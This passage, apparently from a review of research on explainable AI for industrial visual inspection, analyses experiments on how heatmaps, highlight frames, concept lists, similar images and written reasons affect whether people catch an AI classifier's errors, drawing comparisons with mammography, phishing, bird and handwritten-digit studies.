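When the AI raises a false alarm, the frame marks a single spot, and people can see at a glance that the bar there is intact. Without the frame, they had to search all 81 bars before they could be fairly sure the alarm was false. In the second experiment, the frame cut their average response time on false alarms from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds without reducing their accuracy. It also cut the time they spent looking at the rest of the mould from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds.

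The frame appears only when the AI reports a defect, so it cannot point people to defects the AI misses. In those cases the screen looks exactly as it does with black-box AI, and the person has to search the whole mould even though the AI has reported no defect. In the second experiment, people's eyes landed on the fracture the AI had missed in 68.4% of these trials in the highlight block and 68.9% in the black-box block.

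That explains the time saved, but not the gap between the two catch rates, which existed even without frames. With black-box AI, people in the second experiment caught 90.5% of the false alarms and 56.9% of the misses. People have to find a defect to catch a miss, but they can catch a false alarm just by not seeing one. The high catch rate for false alarms is therefore poor evidence of skill, as it was for the circuit boards.

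People also have to trust their own eyes over the AI's "okay", and they did not always do so. In the highlight block, they looked at or very near the fracture the AI had missed in 68.4% of trials but rejected the mould in only 49.1%, so in roughly one trial in five they looked there and still accepted the mould. Some of those glances were probably too brief for people to notice the fracture. But the AI's verdict also seems to have influenced them, because even with black-box AI they overlooked 43.1% of fractures when the AI had called the chocolate okay and about 32% when it had called it faulty.

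If people expect the system to frame every fault, a mould without a frame might look safer to them than it would without highlighting. People's error rate on faults the AI missed rose slightly with highlights in both experiments, by 2.6 and 7.8 points. Neither rise is significant, but with 30 people per experiment, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Müller and colleagues found that people accepted good moulds faster in the highlight block, even though those moulds had no frames in either block. This is what one would expect if the missing frame reassured them. They doubt that this reassurance did much harm, because people spent less time on the missed faults than on the good moulds and had often found the fault before reassurance could cut their search short.

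The two catch rates give a factory that relies on untrained checkers a reason to choose a cut-off that produces more false alarms and fewer misses. The checkers will correct most of the false alarms, and they can do it quickly with the frame.

### How a misplaced highlight cuts the search short

When the highlight is misplaced, the AI's message is still correct and the mould should be rejected, so a person who followed the message without checking would make no mistake. But participants checked the highlighted area, saw an intact bar, and approved the mould in 54.1% of these trials in the second experiment.

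Eye tracking showed that people looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds after a misplaced highlight, compared with 2.6 seconds on the twin moulds without a highlight. They looked at the fracture in 53.6% of trials with a misplaced highlight and 74.9% of trials without one. In the first experiment, the time spent looking at the rest of the mould fell from 1.2 to 0.7 seconds, and people looked at the fault in 75.5% of trials instead of 85.8%.

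These falls are nearly large enough to explain all the extra errors. In the second experiment, the share of trials in which people looked at the defect fell by 21 points and the error rate rose by 25 points. In the first, both changed by about 10 points. So the wrong frame caused most of the extra errors by keeping people from looking at the defect, and few, if any, by making them doubt a defect they had seen.

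Response times alone would not have revealed these effects. They hardly changed (2.9 seconds with the misplaced highlight, 3.1 without) because people searched for less time but spent most of the time saved looking at the empty frame. Müller and colleagues believed their study was the first to connect the effects of such marks with how people search. But it had at least one forerunner in medicine, *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020), which used eye tracking to examine the drawbacks of detection aids for mammograms.

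Participants also varied widely around these averages. Few skipped the search altogether, and search time varied gradually from one person to the next. In the second experiment, individual error rates on moulds with misplaced highlights covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%, and participants who approved most of these moulds tended to work quickly.

In Müller and colleagues' study, people shown highlights made errors about as often when the highlight was misplaced (54.1%) as when the AI missed the defect (50.9%). Misplaced highlights look so harmful because the comparison is with people without highlights, who knew from the message that something was wrong and kept searching. A misplaced highlight effectively removed the benefit of a correct alarm, so a factory would have done better on those moulds to show the alarm without a highlight.

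### Half as many errors, or no difference?

In the second experiment, people made errors on 24.3% of the 150 moulds with black-box AI and 12.5% with highlights. Yet the paper reports no overall effect, with error rates of 23.5% and 23.2%. Both pairs of figures are correct, but they are averaged differently. The first pair gives every mould equal weight, while the second averages the five rows of the table, so each kind of decision counts for a fifth, however often it occurred.

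In a block of 150 moulds, the highlights prevented about 21.6 errors on the 70 correctly marked defects and caused about 3.7 extra errors on the 15 misplaced highlights. The other three kinds of case add up to less than one further error. The net gain is about 17 moulds, or roughly 12% of the block. When all five kinds count equally, the benefit on correct highlights counts for much less. The 30.8-point fall in the error rate on those cases is then nearly cancelled by rises of 24.8 points on misplaced highlights and 7.8 points on misses.

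Equal weighting suits the researchers' question of how the effect depends on the kind of decision. For a factory, the error rate over all decisions is the right measure, provided that it is calculated with the factory's own mix of decisions instead of the experiment's. The weighting also matters in the first experiment, where the error rates were 14.3% and 8.7% over all moulds but 13.9% and 13.5% when the five kinds count equally.

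The 30 people in the first experiment also judged some moulds without AI, and they made about as many errors as with black-box AI. On average, their work improved only with the highlights.

### How many misplaced highlights are too many?

Highlights help with one group of correctly reported defects and do harm with the other, so there must be a mix at which they make no difference. Suppose a share m of the correctly reported defects has a misplaced highlight. Let b be the fall in the error rate when the highlight is on the defect, and k the rise when it is misplaced. The benefit and the cost cancel when

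(1 − m)·b = m·k, which gives m = b / (b + k)

In the second experiment, b was 30.8 points and k was 24.8, so m is 30.8 / 55.6, or about 55%. In the first, b was 14.3 points and k was 10.2, so m is about 58%. Harder defects more than doubled both the benefit b and the harm k but barely changed their ratio. The actual share in both experiments was just under 18%, far below m, which is why people did so much better with highlights overall.

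The 55% is a rough figure. With only 30 people, the cost k could plausibly lie anywhere between 13 and 37 points, which puts the break-even point between about 45% and 70%. (This treats the two blocks as if different people had done them, because the paper does not give the spread of the individual differences.)

Weighting benefit and cost equally is fair here because every error in the calculation is a defective mould that passes inspection. The calculation can reasonably leave out the AI's misses, its false alarms and the good moulds it accepted, because the highlights made no significant difference in those cases. It applies only to people who would otherwise overlook about a third of the defects.

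The weakest assumption is that b and k stay the same as m changes. If m were 55%, most highlights on defective moulds would be in the wrong place, and people would surely notice and start to ignore them. When misplaced highlights are rare, people may rely on the highlights more and hardly search elsewhere. In the extreme case, they would approve every mould with a misplaced highlight, which would raise k to 70.7 points and lower the break-even point to 30%.

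Real systems can come close to these shares. In Deng's test, 39% of the alarms came from the wrong place. At the rates from the second experiment, highlights of that quality would still reduce errors on reported defects by about 9 points. In the extreme case, the highlights would increase those errors.

### Red frames on mammograms and luggage

Psychologists were studying marks of this kind long before anyone called them explanations. Since the 1990s, they have put arrows, circles and frames on X-rays, luggage scans and pictures of terrain to see whether the marks help people find a tumour, a weapon or a hidden soldier. Correctly placed marks usually help. When a mark is in the wrong place, people often overlook the real target, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. Müller and colleagues cite an experiment by Alberdi and others (2004), in which marks on healthy tissue led mammogram readers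 to conclude that women with cancer did not have it, and one by Goh and others (2005) with a similar result for luggage scans.

In that research, the features that make a mark more helpful also tend to make it more harmful. Complete circles around tumours helped people find what was inside the circles more than broken circles did, but made people worse at finding tumours outside. Marks on luggage scans helped most when the items were hard to recognise or the screeners were inexperienced. Both patterns suggest that untrained inspectors would benefit more than experts from good highlights, but would also be harmed more by bad ones.

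The mammogram experiments in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) most resemble the chocolate study. Participants with no medical training learned to recognise a few example tumours, which the researchers had copied into pictures of healthy breasts, and then searched for them with the help of red frames meant to mark tumours. Of the pictures with a tumour, 60% had the frame on it, 20% had the frame elsewhere and 20% had no frame. People missed the fewest tumours when the frame was in the right place. *The message matters*, a later paper on the same problem, cites earlier experiments in which people overlooked more cancers outside the frame than they would have with no aid.

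The mammogram and chocolate results differ on false alarms. In all three of Kunar and Watson's experiments, a frame on healthy tissue made people more likely to report a tumour. The chocolate participants were not misled by frames that contained no fault, likely because an intact chocolate bar looks like the 80 others and the only difficulty is finding the fault. Healthy breast tissue has many dense patches that could pass for a tumour, and a frame around one can lead people to report it. Many factory products are more like breast tissue than chocolate. On cast metal, wood or woven cloth, a frame may surround a harmless irregularity, and someone who has never learned which irregularities matter cannot dismiss it at a glance. The 93% catch rate for false alarms probably applies only where a good part has one fixed appearance.

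A frame can also make people search more. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI frames and, at least two weeks later, without them. When the frame was on the tumour, the radiologists found it sooner, then looked at more of the lungs and took almost five seconds longer. They were professionals with no stated time limit, and they knew that the frames were about 80% reliable. Even so, the published rates imply that one of them found 8 of 12 tumours without frames and none of the same 12 when a frame was away from the tumour. The other two did no worse with the misplaced frames than without them. Three readers and 12 images prove little, but the differences between individuals resemble those in the chocolate experiments.

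### Were people being economical?

Müller and colleagues do not think that their participants trusted the AI too much. Someone who trusted it blindly would have accepted every AI miss, rejected every good mould after a false alarm, and made no errors with misplaced highlights, but the participants did none of these things. In the conference summary *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld say that people sometimes "merely check" the AI's "specific suggestion" without properly considering alternatives.

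The researchers suggest two possible reasons for this. People may not have known that a correct decision can come with a wrong highlight, or they may have been saving effort, because checking a frame takes a moment and checking 80 other bars takes several seconds. The researchers compare the task with a classifier that labels a photograph "dog" but highlights the grass. Anyone can see the dog, so nobody would conclude from the highlight that it isn't there. In the chocolate mould, the evidence that the AI is right is tedious to find, and people judged the AI by the evidence it appeared to have used.

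False alarms and misplaced highlights were equally common, so half of all empty frames appeared on good moulds and half on moulds with a fault elsewhere. A person who stopped at an empty frame and approved the mould was therefore right only half the time. Across these two kinds of mould, the highlights in the second experiment raised the error rate from 19.4% to 30.4% and saved an average of 0.6 seconds per mould. That is one additional error for every five or six seconds saved, compared with one for about every four seconds in the first experiment. The time saved was not worth the additional errors unless a defective mould matters less than a few seconds of an inspector's time.

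The participants had no means of knowing that. Nobody had told them how far to trust an empty frame, and those who stopped searching never saw the faults that would have taught them. Their instructions were to move on as quickly as possible when a mould was fine. Across the whole block, relying on the frames also halved their errors and saved more than a second per mould. "Economical" is a fair description of their behaviour given what they knew, but it still involved a kind of misplaced trust, since they assumed that the frame showed all the evidence the AI had.

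If that assumption is the cause, telling people that frames can be wrong should fix the problem. Kunar and Watson tested this and found that a mild warning had no measurable effect. In their second experiment, they told half of the participants that the frames were often incorrect and instructed them: "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". These participants missed fewer tumours outside the frame and raised fewer false alarms than a group told to use the frames. But the evidence for both improvements is weak, and the frames still influenced the participants who were told to ignore them. When only 10% of the pictures had a tumour, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed tumours.

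Kunar and Watson suspect that a bright red frame draws the eye whether or not the person wants it to, in which case saving effort would be only part of the explanation. Their experiment cannot settle this, because most of the frames were on a tumour and people may have sensibly decided to keep using them. Time pressure is an unlikely explanation, as participants had ten seconds and used fewer than two.

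Changing when people see the AI's marks may work better than a warning. Kunar and Watson report that, in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer tumours when they searched the image before seeing the marks. Marks shown afterwards cannot cut that first search short. On a production line, searching first would use up most of the time that highlights save.

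### Moulds with several faults

Real moulds can have more than one fault, and the AI may highlight one and overlook another. Müller and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment on this, which Müller, Mangold and others presented at a conference in 2023. A small group of participants stopped looking for further faults once a highlight had shown them one, but most kept looking. The over-reliance predicted for this situation in the German Research Foundation's project description therefore appeared in only a minority of people. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the same lapse, in which someone finds one abnormality and overlooks the next.

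Stopping the search early does no harm when one fault is enough to discard the mould. It is a problem if the inspector has to record every fault so that someone can trace the cause, or if the highlighted fault is trivial and the missed one is serious.

Another chocolate experiment, Müller and Knoll's *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, tested how people judge the seriousness of a fault. Every bar was faulty, and participants decided whether each was still good enough to keep, with a heatmap on half of the trials. The heatmaps had no effect overall, but they led people to discard more bars when the fault was large and inconspicuous, and fewer when it was small and striking. These shifts appeared only when people relied on the heatmap without inspecting the original photograph.

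## Do written reasons, named features or similar images work better than heatmaps?

A heatmap shows where a classifier found something unusual, but the person still has to work out what it is. A list of named features can show that the classifier detected a hole, a written reason can describe the damage, and a similar image can show an earlier part with the same fault. No experiment has yet shown that any of these helps non-experts catch more AI errors in factory inspection than a heatmap does. Outside factory inspection, named features helped people catch an AI's errors about phishing emails, but not about birds. Written reasons look riskier because doctors and medical students accepted more wrong findings with a written explanation than with a heatmap.

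### How a concept bottleneck model decides

An ordinary image classifier gets from the photograph to its decision through thousands of internal numbers that have no names. A concept bottleneck model has to go through a short list of named features, called concepts. One part of the model, g, takes the image x and gives each concept a score. Another part, f, calculates the decision from these scores:

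decision = f(g(x))

The scores are the bottleneck. Since f gets only the scores and not the photograph, nothing in the image can affect the decision except through them. In the simplest design, f multiplies each score by a weight learned in training and adds up the results, so each concept's contribution is

contribution = weight × score

Stropeni and colleagues built such a model for inspection, called CONVAD, which ranks the concepts by the size of their contributions and displays the ranking. (The products are exact only if the last step really is a weighted sum. The supplement describes it as a small network with eight neurons, which would probably make them approximate.)

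The table shows how a model might score a hazelnut with a small hole in it. A positive score means the model treats the feature as present, a negative score means it treats the feature as absent, and a total above zero means "defective". The features are from CONVAD's hazelnut list, but the numbers are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Score, hole recognised | Contribution | Score, hole overlooked | Contribution |
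|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Dark interior | 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Uneven tone | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Visible ink | 0.7 | −2.0 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Total | | | +3.0 | | −3.0 |

If the model overlooks the hole, that is an AI miss. A highlight frame doesn't help with a miss, but a concept list gives people something to check, because "hole: absent" appears next to a photograph of a nut with a hole. They can also correct that entry. Changing the score for "hole" from −1.0 to +2.0 raises the total by 4.5 to +1.5, so the model now rejects the nut. CONVAD allows this kind of correction by replacing the score with a typical high or low value from the training data.

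In real concept lists, many concepts also occur on good parts, though less often than on bad ones, so "uneven tone" in the list doesn't mean that a nut is defective. A hole is easy to see, but deciding whether a hazelnut's tone is uneven takes some experience of hazelnuts. Stropeni and colleagues had an AI model label the training photographs and compared its hazelnut labels with correct ones. For the concepts that indicate defects, the model was right on average 71% of the time when it marked one as present, and it found 72% of the real cases. It had most trouble with diffuse features such as uneven tone, which the researchers say can be arbitrary even for an expert.

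A fixed list of concepts also has no entry for a defect that nobody thought of. CONVAD therefore has a second branch, which makes a heatmap and can reject a part on its own. This branch determined the outcome in 9 to 12% of cases, depending on how much training data the system had. In those cases, the list still appears on the screen but doesn't explain the decision.

### A sentence about the same hazelnut

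A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, might describe the nut like this: "There is a small dark hole near the tip, probably made by an insect." This description is easier to read than a ranking of concepts, and it gives a location. The model can also describe a fault that is not on any list.

But the written reason need not match the calculation behind the decision. The model may have reacted to a shadow and then produced the most likely reason for rejecting a hazelnut. Deleting the word "hole" from that reason would not change the decision, whereas a concept bottleneck model uses its score for "hole" to calculate the total. Stropeni and colleagues also point out that a vision-language model may judge a product by general knowledge, so it may report a harmless discolouration as a fault even if every part in the factory has it. A system trained on that factory's parts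 would treat the discolouration as normal.

An unfaithful written reason can still help people catch errors. If the model rejects an intact nut and the written reason cites a hole, a person can see that there is no hole, whatever caused the rejection. Problems arise when the reason matches the image but the decision is still wrong.

### What "effective" meant in the CONVAD study

Stropeni and colleagues compared CONVAD with Anomaly-OV and AnomalyGPT, two systems that give explanations in prose. The 32 participants were graduate students and researchers, and the task required no knowledge of the products. The images came from MVTec and VisA, two standard collections of photographs of industrial products. Participants saw an image with the AI's prediction and explanation, and a heatmap if the system produced one. They then said whether the prediction seemed correct (yes, no or unsure) and whether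 the explanation was helpful (yes, partly or no).

| System | Responses | Effective | Misleading | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONVAD | 196 | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |
| Anomaly-OV | 196 | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| AnomalyGPT | 190 | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |

The paper gives only the total of 582 responses, but the percentages fit these three group sizes. With those sizes, there were 6 misleading responses for CONVAD, 23 for Anomaly-OV and 35 for AnomalyGPT.

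These figures are not the error detection rates that inspection research needs, although they look similar. The researchers combined the two answers as follows and counted every "unsure" as neither.

| The AI's prediction | The participant's verdict | Explanation at least partly helpful | Explanation unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Effective | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong (error caught) | Effective | Neither |
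| Wrong | Right (error accepted) | Misleading | Neither |
| Right | Wrong (wrong objection) | Misleading | Neither |

"Effective" therefore covers both accepting a correct decision and catching a wrong one. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 parts, and two people find every explanation helpful. One accepts all 100 decisions. The other catches all ten errors but objects to ten correct decisions. The explanations score 90% effective and 10% misleading for both people, although the first has an error detection rate of 0% and the second 100%.

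The "misleading" measure has the same problem. The paper's results table describes it as convincing the user "to trust a wrong prediction", but the formula also counts correct predictions that the user rejected. CONVAD's six misleading cases could therefore be wrong predictions that users accepted, correct predictions that they rejected, or a mixture.

The "neither" column may include some cases where the explanation helped someone catch an AI error. Someone who reads "hole", sees an intact nut and overrules the AI has used the explanation as intended. But if they then call it unhelpful because it was wrong, their response doesn't count as effective.

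The comparison between the systems has weaknesses too. Each system kept its own mix of right and wrong predictions, so one that was wrong less often would get better scores even if nobody read its explanations. Only 7.7% of the images appeared with more than one system. Anomaly-OV had no heatmap, so some of CONVAD's lead over it could come from the heatmap rather than the concepts, although AnomalyGPT had a heatmap and still came last. Nobody judged the images without an explanation.

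Participants rated CONVAD and Anomaly-OV about equally helpful, with at least partial approval in 84.2% and 81.7% of responses. But when people found the explanation at least partly helpful and were sure of their verdict, they were wrong in about 4% of responses for CONVAD, 16% for Anomaly-OV and 36% for AnomalyGPT. Stropeni and colleagues attribute CONVAD's advantage to the direct link between its concepts and its decisions. That is plausible, but easier images or fewer AI errors would produce the same pattern.

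### Phishing emails and sparrows

A better test of named features comes from outside industry. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, recruited people online and measured how often they were right when the AI was wrong. In one experiment, 363 people sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart after seeing three example photographs of each. Everyone judged ten items and got no feedback. For those who had AI support, the AI was wrong about two of the ten.

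Some participants worked without AI. A black-box group saw only the AI's label. Others saw the label and six features in boxes, blue if detected and grey if not. The features included time pressure and a request to open an attachment for emails, and a striped chest and a white throat for sparrows. A last group could also click the boxes to switch features on or off and see whether the label changed.

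| Task | What people saw | AI errors caught | Correct AI decisions overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Label only | 55% | about 12% |
| Emails | Label and features | 68% | about 13% |
| Sparrows | Label only | about 55% | 15% |
| Sparrows | Label and features | about 50% | 10% |
| Sparrows | Label and clickable features | 60% | 11% |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages. Those for caught sparrow errors could be off by four or five points.)

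With emails, the features raised the error detection rate by 13 points and hardly affected wrong objections. A factory would want this kind of gain. The circuit-board heatmap produced a similar gain, but the chocolate frames did not. However, the evidence for the email result is not strong. The difference is only just significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (P = 0.047). Also, people with clickable features had all the same information and more, but did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails.

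People without any AI did about as well on the misclassified emails as people who saw the features, so the feature list may have done little more than cancel the influence of a wrong label. That is still useful if the label has to be shown anyway, but less useful than helping people see something they would otherwise have missed.

With sparrows, the features didn't significantly help people catch the AI's errors. People who saw them overruled fewer correct labels than people who saw only the label, which resembles the effect of heatmaps, but that difference wasn't significant either. The result on errors is a little surprising, because the boxes should have revealed them. When Bogani and colleagues gave the second part of the model the correct features of 59 test birds, it named every species correctly. A wrong label should therefore mean that the model had misjudged a feature, and the features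 were visible in the photographs.

One possible reason is that the boxes left out the weights and the strength of the scores. According to the instructions, the same set of blue boxes could lead to different labels. A person who notices a wrong box therefore can't tell how much it affected the outcome. In the hazelnut example, a mistake about the hole reverses the decision, but a slight mistake about the ink does not.

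Clicking on the boxes is a way to find out, but in both experiments about 35% of the people who could click never did. The others mostly clicked where they should. With sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected features and 5% of the correct ones. They identified 88% of birds correctly when they had changed something and 79% when they had not. Leaving out those who never clicked raises the error detection rate from 60% to 65%. People who click may be more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, since leaving out the same kind of people made no comparable difference with emails.

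A correct decision can also come with a wrong feature, just as it can come with a misplaced highlight. An inspector who reads "visible ink" beside a rejected hazelnut, and finds no ink, might approve a nut with a hole in it. The sparrow experiment offers weak evidence of this effect. People who could not change the boxes tended to follow correct labels less often as the number of wrong boxes rose, while people who could change them did not. The difference between the two groups was significant (P = 0.042), but the decline in the first group was not significant by itself, and the analysis was exploratory.

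### Similar images with a frame around the reason

A system can also show another hazelnut that had a hole, instead of naming the hole. A whole photograph doesn't show which similarity mattered, so *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) shows both pictures with a frame around the matching part of each. The method first finds the region of the new image that contributed most to the decision. It then searches the 50 most similar training images for the region whose internal description is closest, much as PatchCore compares patches. It considers only regions that were more than a fifth as important to the classification of their training image as that image's most important region.

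The 163 participants, recruited online, judged 24 photographs of everyday things that a classifier had labelled wrongly, plus 8 correctly labelled ones as attention checks. A similar image accompanied every label. Each participant saw frames on half of the misclassified photographs, and the half varied between participants. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each label was correct, so a lower rating was better for the 24 wrong labels.

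Frames did not make people more critical of the wrong labels. Most of these labels were so obviously wrong that people rejected them with or without frames. For four ambiguous photographs in one of the two sets, people rated the wrong labels as more correct with frames (3.04 on average) than without (2.83). One of these photographs showed a pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier had called "lemon". Kenny and colleagues consider the higher rating sensible, because the frame shows that the classifier based its label on a real lemon.

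This effect would be a problem for inspectors. If a classifier mistakes a natural scar on a hazelnut for a hole, it can frame the scar and a real hole in a second nut. The two may look alike, which is probably why the classifier got it wrong, and someone who has never learned the difference has no reason to object. But the evidence for the effect is weak. The researchers singled out the ambiguous pictures after seeing the ratings, found the effect in only one set, and used a one-sided test (P = 0.036, or about 0.07 two-sided).

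The same experiment shows how easily differences between images can be mistaken for effects of the explanations. The wrong labels in one set of images looked more plausible than those in the other. Kenny and colleagues note that if every participant had seen the frames on the same set, the frames would have appeared to raise or lower the ratings, depending on the set. The experiment avoided this by varying which set had frames. The CONVAD study had no such safeguard, and its participants judged mostly different images for each system.

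In a food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, similar images helped people more than named features did when the AI was wrong. But people were estimating the fat in meals, which is very different from industrial inspection, and the experiment had no heatmaps.

### When a fluent text supports a wrong decision

A written reason can also accompany a heatmap. For the Siemens circuit board, Truss and colleagues gave a language model a picture of the heatmap and background information about the system. The output was roughly 190 words long and included advice to check the bright area beside a connector for a missing, incorrect, misaligned or faulty component. It also included a useful caution for beginners, that a heatmap does not show which kind of defect is present or why it occurred. But the language model had no access to the classifier's workings, and its advice would presumably have been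 much the same if the heatmap had highlighted a speck of dust.

Participants gave the circuit-board example higher ratings for understanding with the text, and their trust in the prediction rose by 0.40 points on the five-point scale. Yet they spent a median of only 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings, compared with 16.0 seconds without the text. Reading 190 words takes most people about three quarters of a minute. The typical participant can't have read it all, so part of the increase may come from seeing that an explanation was there. Truss and colleagues themselves mention an illusion of understanding as one possible reason for the results. (In an earlier round with 63 people and an older language model, the time on this page roughly doubled, to 31.6 seconds.)

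The gain in trust is also less certain than the gain in understanding. Everyone in the study rated the examples both with and without text. In the first half of the session, when each person had seen only one version, the average gain in understanding across all seven examples was still 0.35 points, but the gain in trust was only 0.10 points and not significant.

The evidence on how written explanations affect people when the AI is wrong comes from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases. All had training in reading such images, but none were specialist radiologists. Each judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The advice for each X-ray was a single finding, such as pneumonia, which the participant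 rated as definitely present, maybe present or not present.

Much of the danger came from how the system produced its texts. It first predicted a finding, then generated a reason for it in language learned from real radiology reports. If it predicted pneumonia, it gave reasons for diagnosing pneumonia, whether or not the patient had it.

When the advice was wrong, participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often with the text than with the heatmap, and 7.3 points less often than with both together. Across all cases, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with the text and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other three displays. This readiness to agree helped when the advice was right but its explanation contained a lot of incorrect information. In those cases, they did 6.6 points better with a text than with a heatmap, because a poor text made them less likely to reject the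 advice than a poor heatmap did. Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the four displays.

So the text mostly made people more likely to accept the classifier's decisions, which lowers both the error detection rate and the wrong objection rate. With a classifier as accurate as the one at Siemens, that could even reduce the total number of mistakes, since nearly all its decisions are right. But if a factory keeps a person on the line to catch the remaining errors, that person would catch fewer of them.

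Written explanations were most persuasive when they described the X-ray fairly accurately but supported a wrong finding. People were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. A similar explanation for a hazelnut might read, "A thin dark line runs from the tip towards the base, which indicates a crack." Anyone can confirm that the line is there, but it takes experience with hazelnuts to know that it is a harmless natural seam. Kayser and colleagues' participants were persuaded despite their medical training, and an untrained inspector would have even less knowledge to rely on.

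Participants nevertheless liked the texts best and the heatmaps least. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with texts, although both used the same classifier. That low opinion may have protected them from the AI's errors, because people who doubt an AI are more likely to check its advice. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, ratings also failed to match how well people caught errors.

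Showing a heatmap next to the text removed much of the harm. When good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, participants also did better with both than with either alone, by 7.1 points compared with the text and 4.5 compared with the heatmap. Perhaps the heatmap let them check the text, for example when the text described a shadow in the left lung but the heatmap highlighted the right lung. Participants took 43.1 seconds per X-ray with both, 42.8 with the text alone and 36.0 without an explanation. The seven seconds added by using both is more time than untrained people in the Siemens experiment spent on an entire circuit board.

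## Why do experts and lay users read the same explanation differently?

Experts and lay users read the same heatmap differently because they have different knowledge to check it against. In one experiment, English speakers given the same kind of explanation caught 77% of a classifier's errors on ordinary digits but 43% on digits from a script they had never learned. Studies of bird and skin disease identification show that people with little knowledge also rely heavily on the AI, which makes them more accurate when it is right but worse at catching its errors. However, some inspection tasks require so little knowledge of the product that a lay user can do most of the checking with a heatmap and a reference photograph.

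### Four steps to catching an error

Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts a circuit board with a small component missing and a metal housing with a scratch slightly longer than the factory allows. Both scored just well enough to pass, but the anomaly heatmap shows a bright patch on each defect. To overrule the classifier, an inspector must find the right region, know what a good part looks like there, judge whether the difference matters, and trust that judgment over the AI's.

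| Step | Missing component | Scratch just over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the region | The heatmap marks it | The heatmap marks it |
| Know what a good part looks like there | The reference photograph shows a component | The photograph shows smooth metal, but housings with short scratches are also good |
| Judge the deviation | The component is there or it isn't | Depends on length, depth and position |
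| Trust that judgment over the AI's | Easy, because the gap is plain to see | Hard without knowing the limit |

The heatmap shows only where to look. This hardly matters for the circuit board, because the reference photograph shows nearly everything else the inspector needs. For the housing, the inspector also needs to know the factory's limit for acceptable flaws, which a picture of a flawless housing can't show.

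People also need knowledge to trust their own judgment. An inspector who sees an empty space on the board has a definite reason to question the AI's decision, but someone who doesn't know whether the scratch is too long might reasonably defer to a classifier that is usually right.

Experts also need less help finding the region. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) cites a study that followed pathologists through training and found that they became steadily more efficient at looking over slides and focusing on the important details. A heatmap therefore shows a beginner where to look, which an experienced inspector partly knows already.

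### Digits that people could and could not read

In their own experiment, Ford and Keane compared how the same people judged a neural network's readings of familiar and unfamiliar handwritten digits. The 96 participants were native English speakers living in the United States, Britain or Ireland. Some of the digits were ordinary ones, and others were from Kannada, a language spoken in the Indian state of Karnataka. With each of the network's answers, participants saw three similar images from its training data, and they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the answer was correct.

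Each set had 12 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, an error rate of 43%, whereas the network was wrong about 4% of the time in normal use. Before each set, participants saw a labelled, typical example of every digit, much as the circuit-board inspectors had a picture of a faultless board. The researchers also matched the two sets using the structural similarity index, the measure on which the Siemens classifier is based, so that the handwritten digits in both sets were about equally close to their typical forms.

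| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 77% | 43% |
| Correct AI decisions overruled | under 1% | 10% |
| Average rating of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Time spent on each wrong answer | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

(A rating of 1 or 2 counts as overruling the network and a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting its answer. The published counts for correct answers imply that the percentages leave out ratings of 3.)

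The participants did fairly well with correct Kannada answers, which mostly looked like the typical example, but they accepted more wrong answers than they caught. They spent as long on the wrong Kannada answers as on the wrong answers for ordinary digits, so they weren't rushing.

Ford and Keane think people lacked a sense of how much each Kannada digit can vary. Someone who grew up with ordinary digits knows that a 2 can have a loop, but that a closed loop at the top makes it an 8. A typical example shows what is normal for a category but little about how far its members can vary. The scratched housing poses the same problem, because a picture of a perfect one doesn't show how imperfect a housing can be before the factory rejects it.

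The gap was still 34 points even with similar images on the screen. It is unknown whether the images narrowed it, because everyone saw them. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment with ordinary digits in which people who saw similar images rated the network's wrong answers as less wrong than people who saw none did. Such images may also have made the Kannada errors harder to catch.

Nobody who could read Kannada took part, so the gap may also have arisen because the Kannada mistakes were harder to spot. The matching compared each handwritten digit with its own typical form, not with the digit the network had mistaken it for. If the Kannada mistakes involved more similar pairs of digits, even fluent readers would have caught fewer of them, but that seems unlikely to account for all 34 points.

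The extra wrong objections would be an even bigger problem in normal use. If the network were wrong 4% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, about 90% of their objections would be right for ordinary digits, compared with about 15% for Kannada digits. Most of the difference comes from people overruling 10% of the network's correct answers on Kannada digits.

### Birdwatchers with wrong explanations

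In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) tested whether experts recognize bad explanations. They asked 136 people to identify birds with the help of an AI whose explanations could be wrong even when its answer was right.

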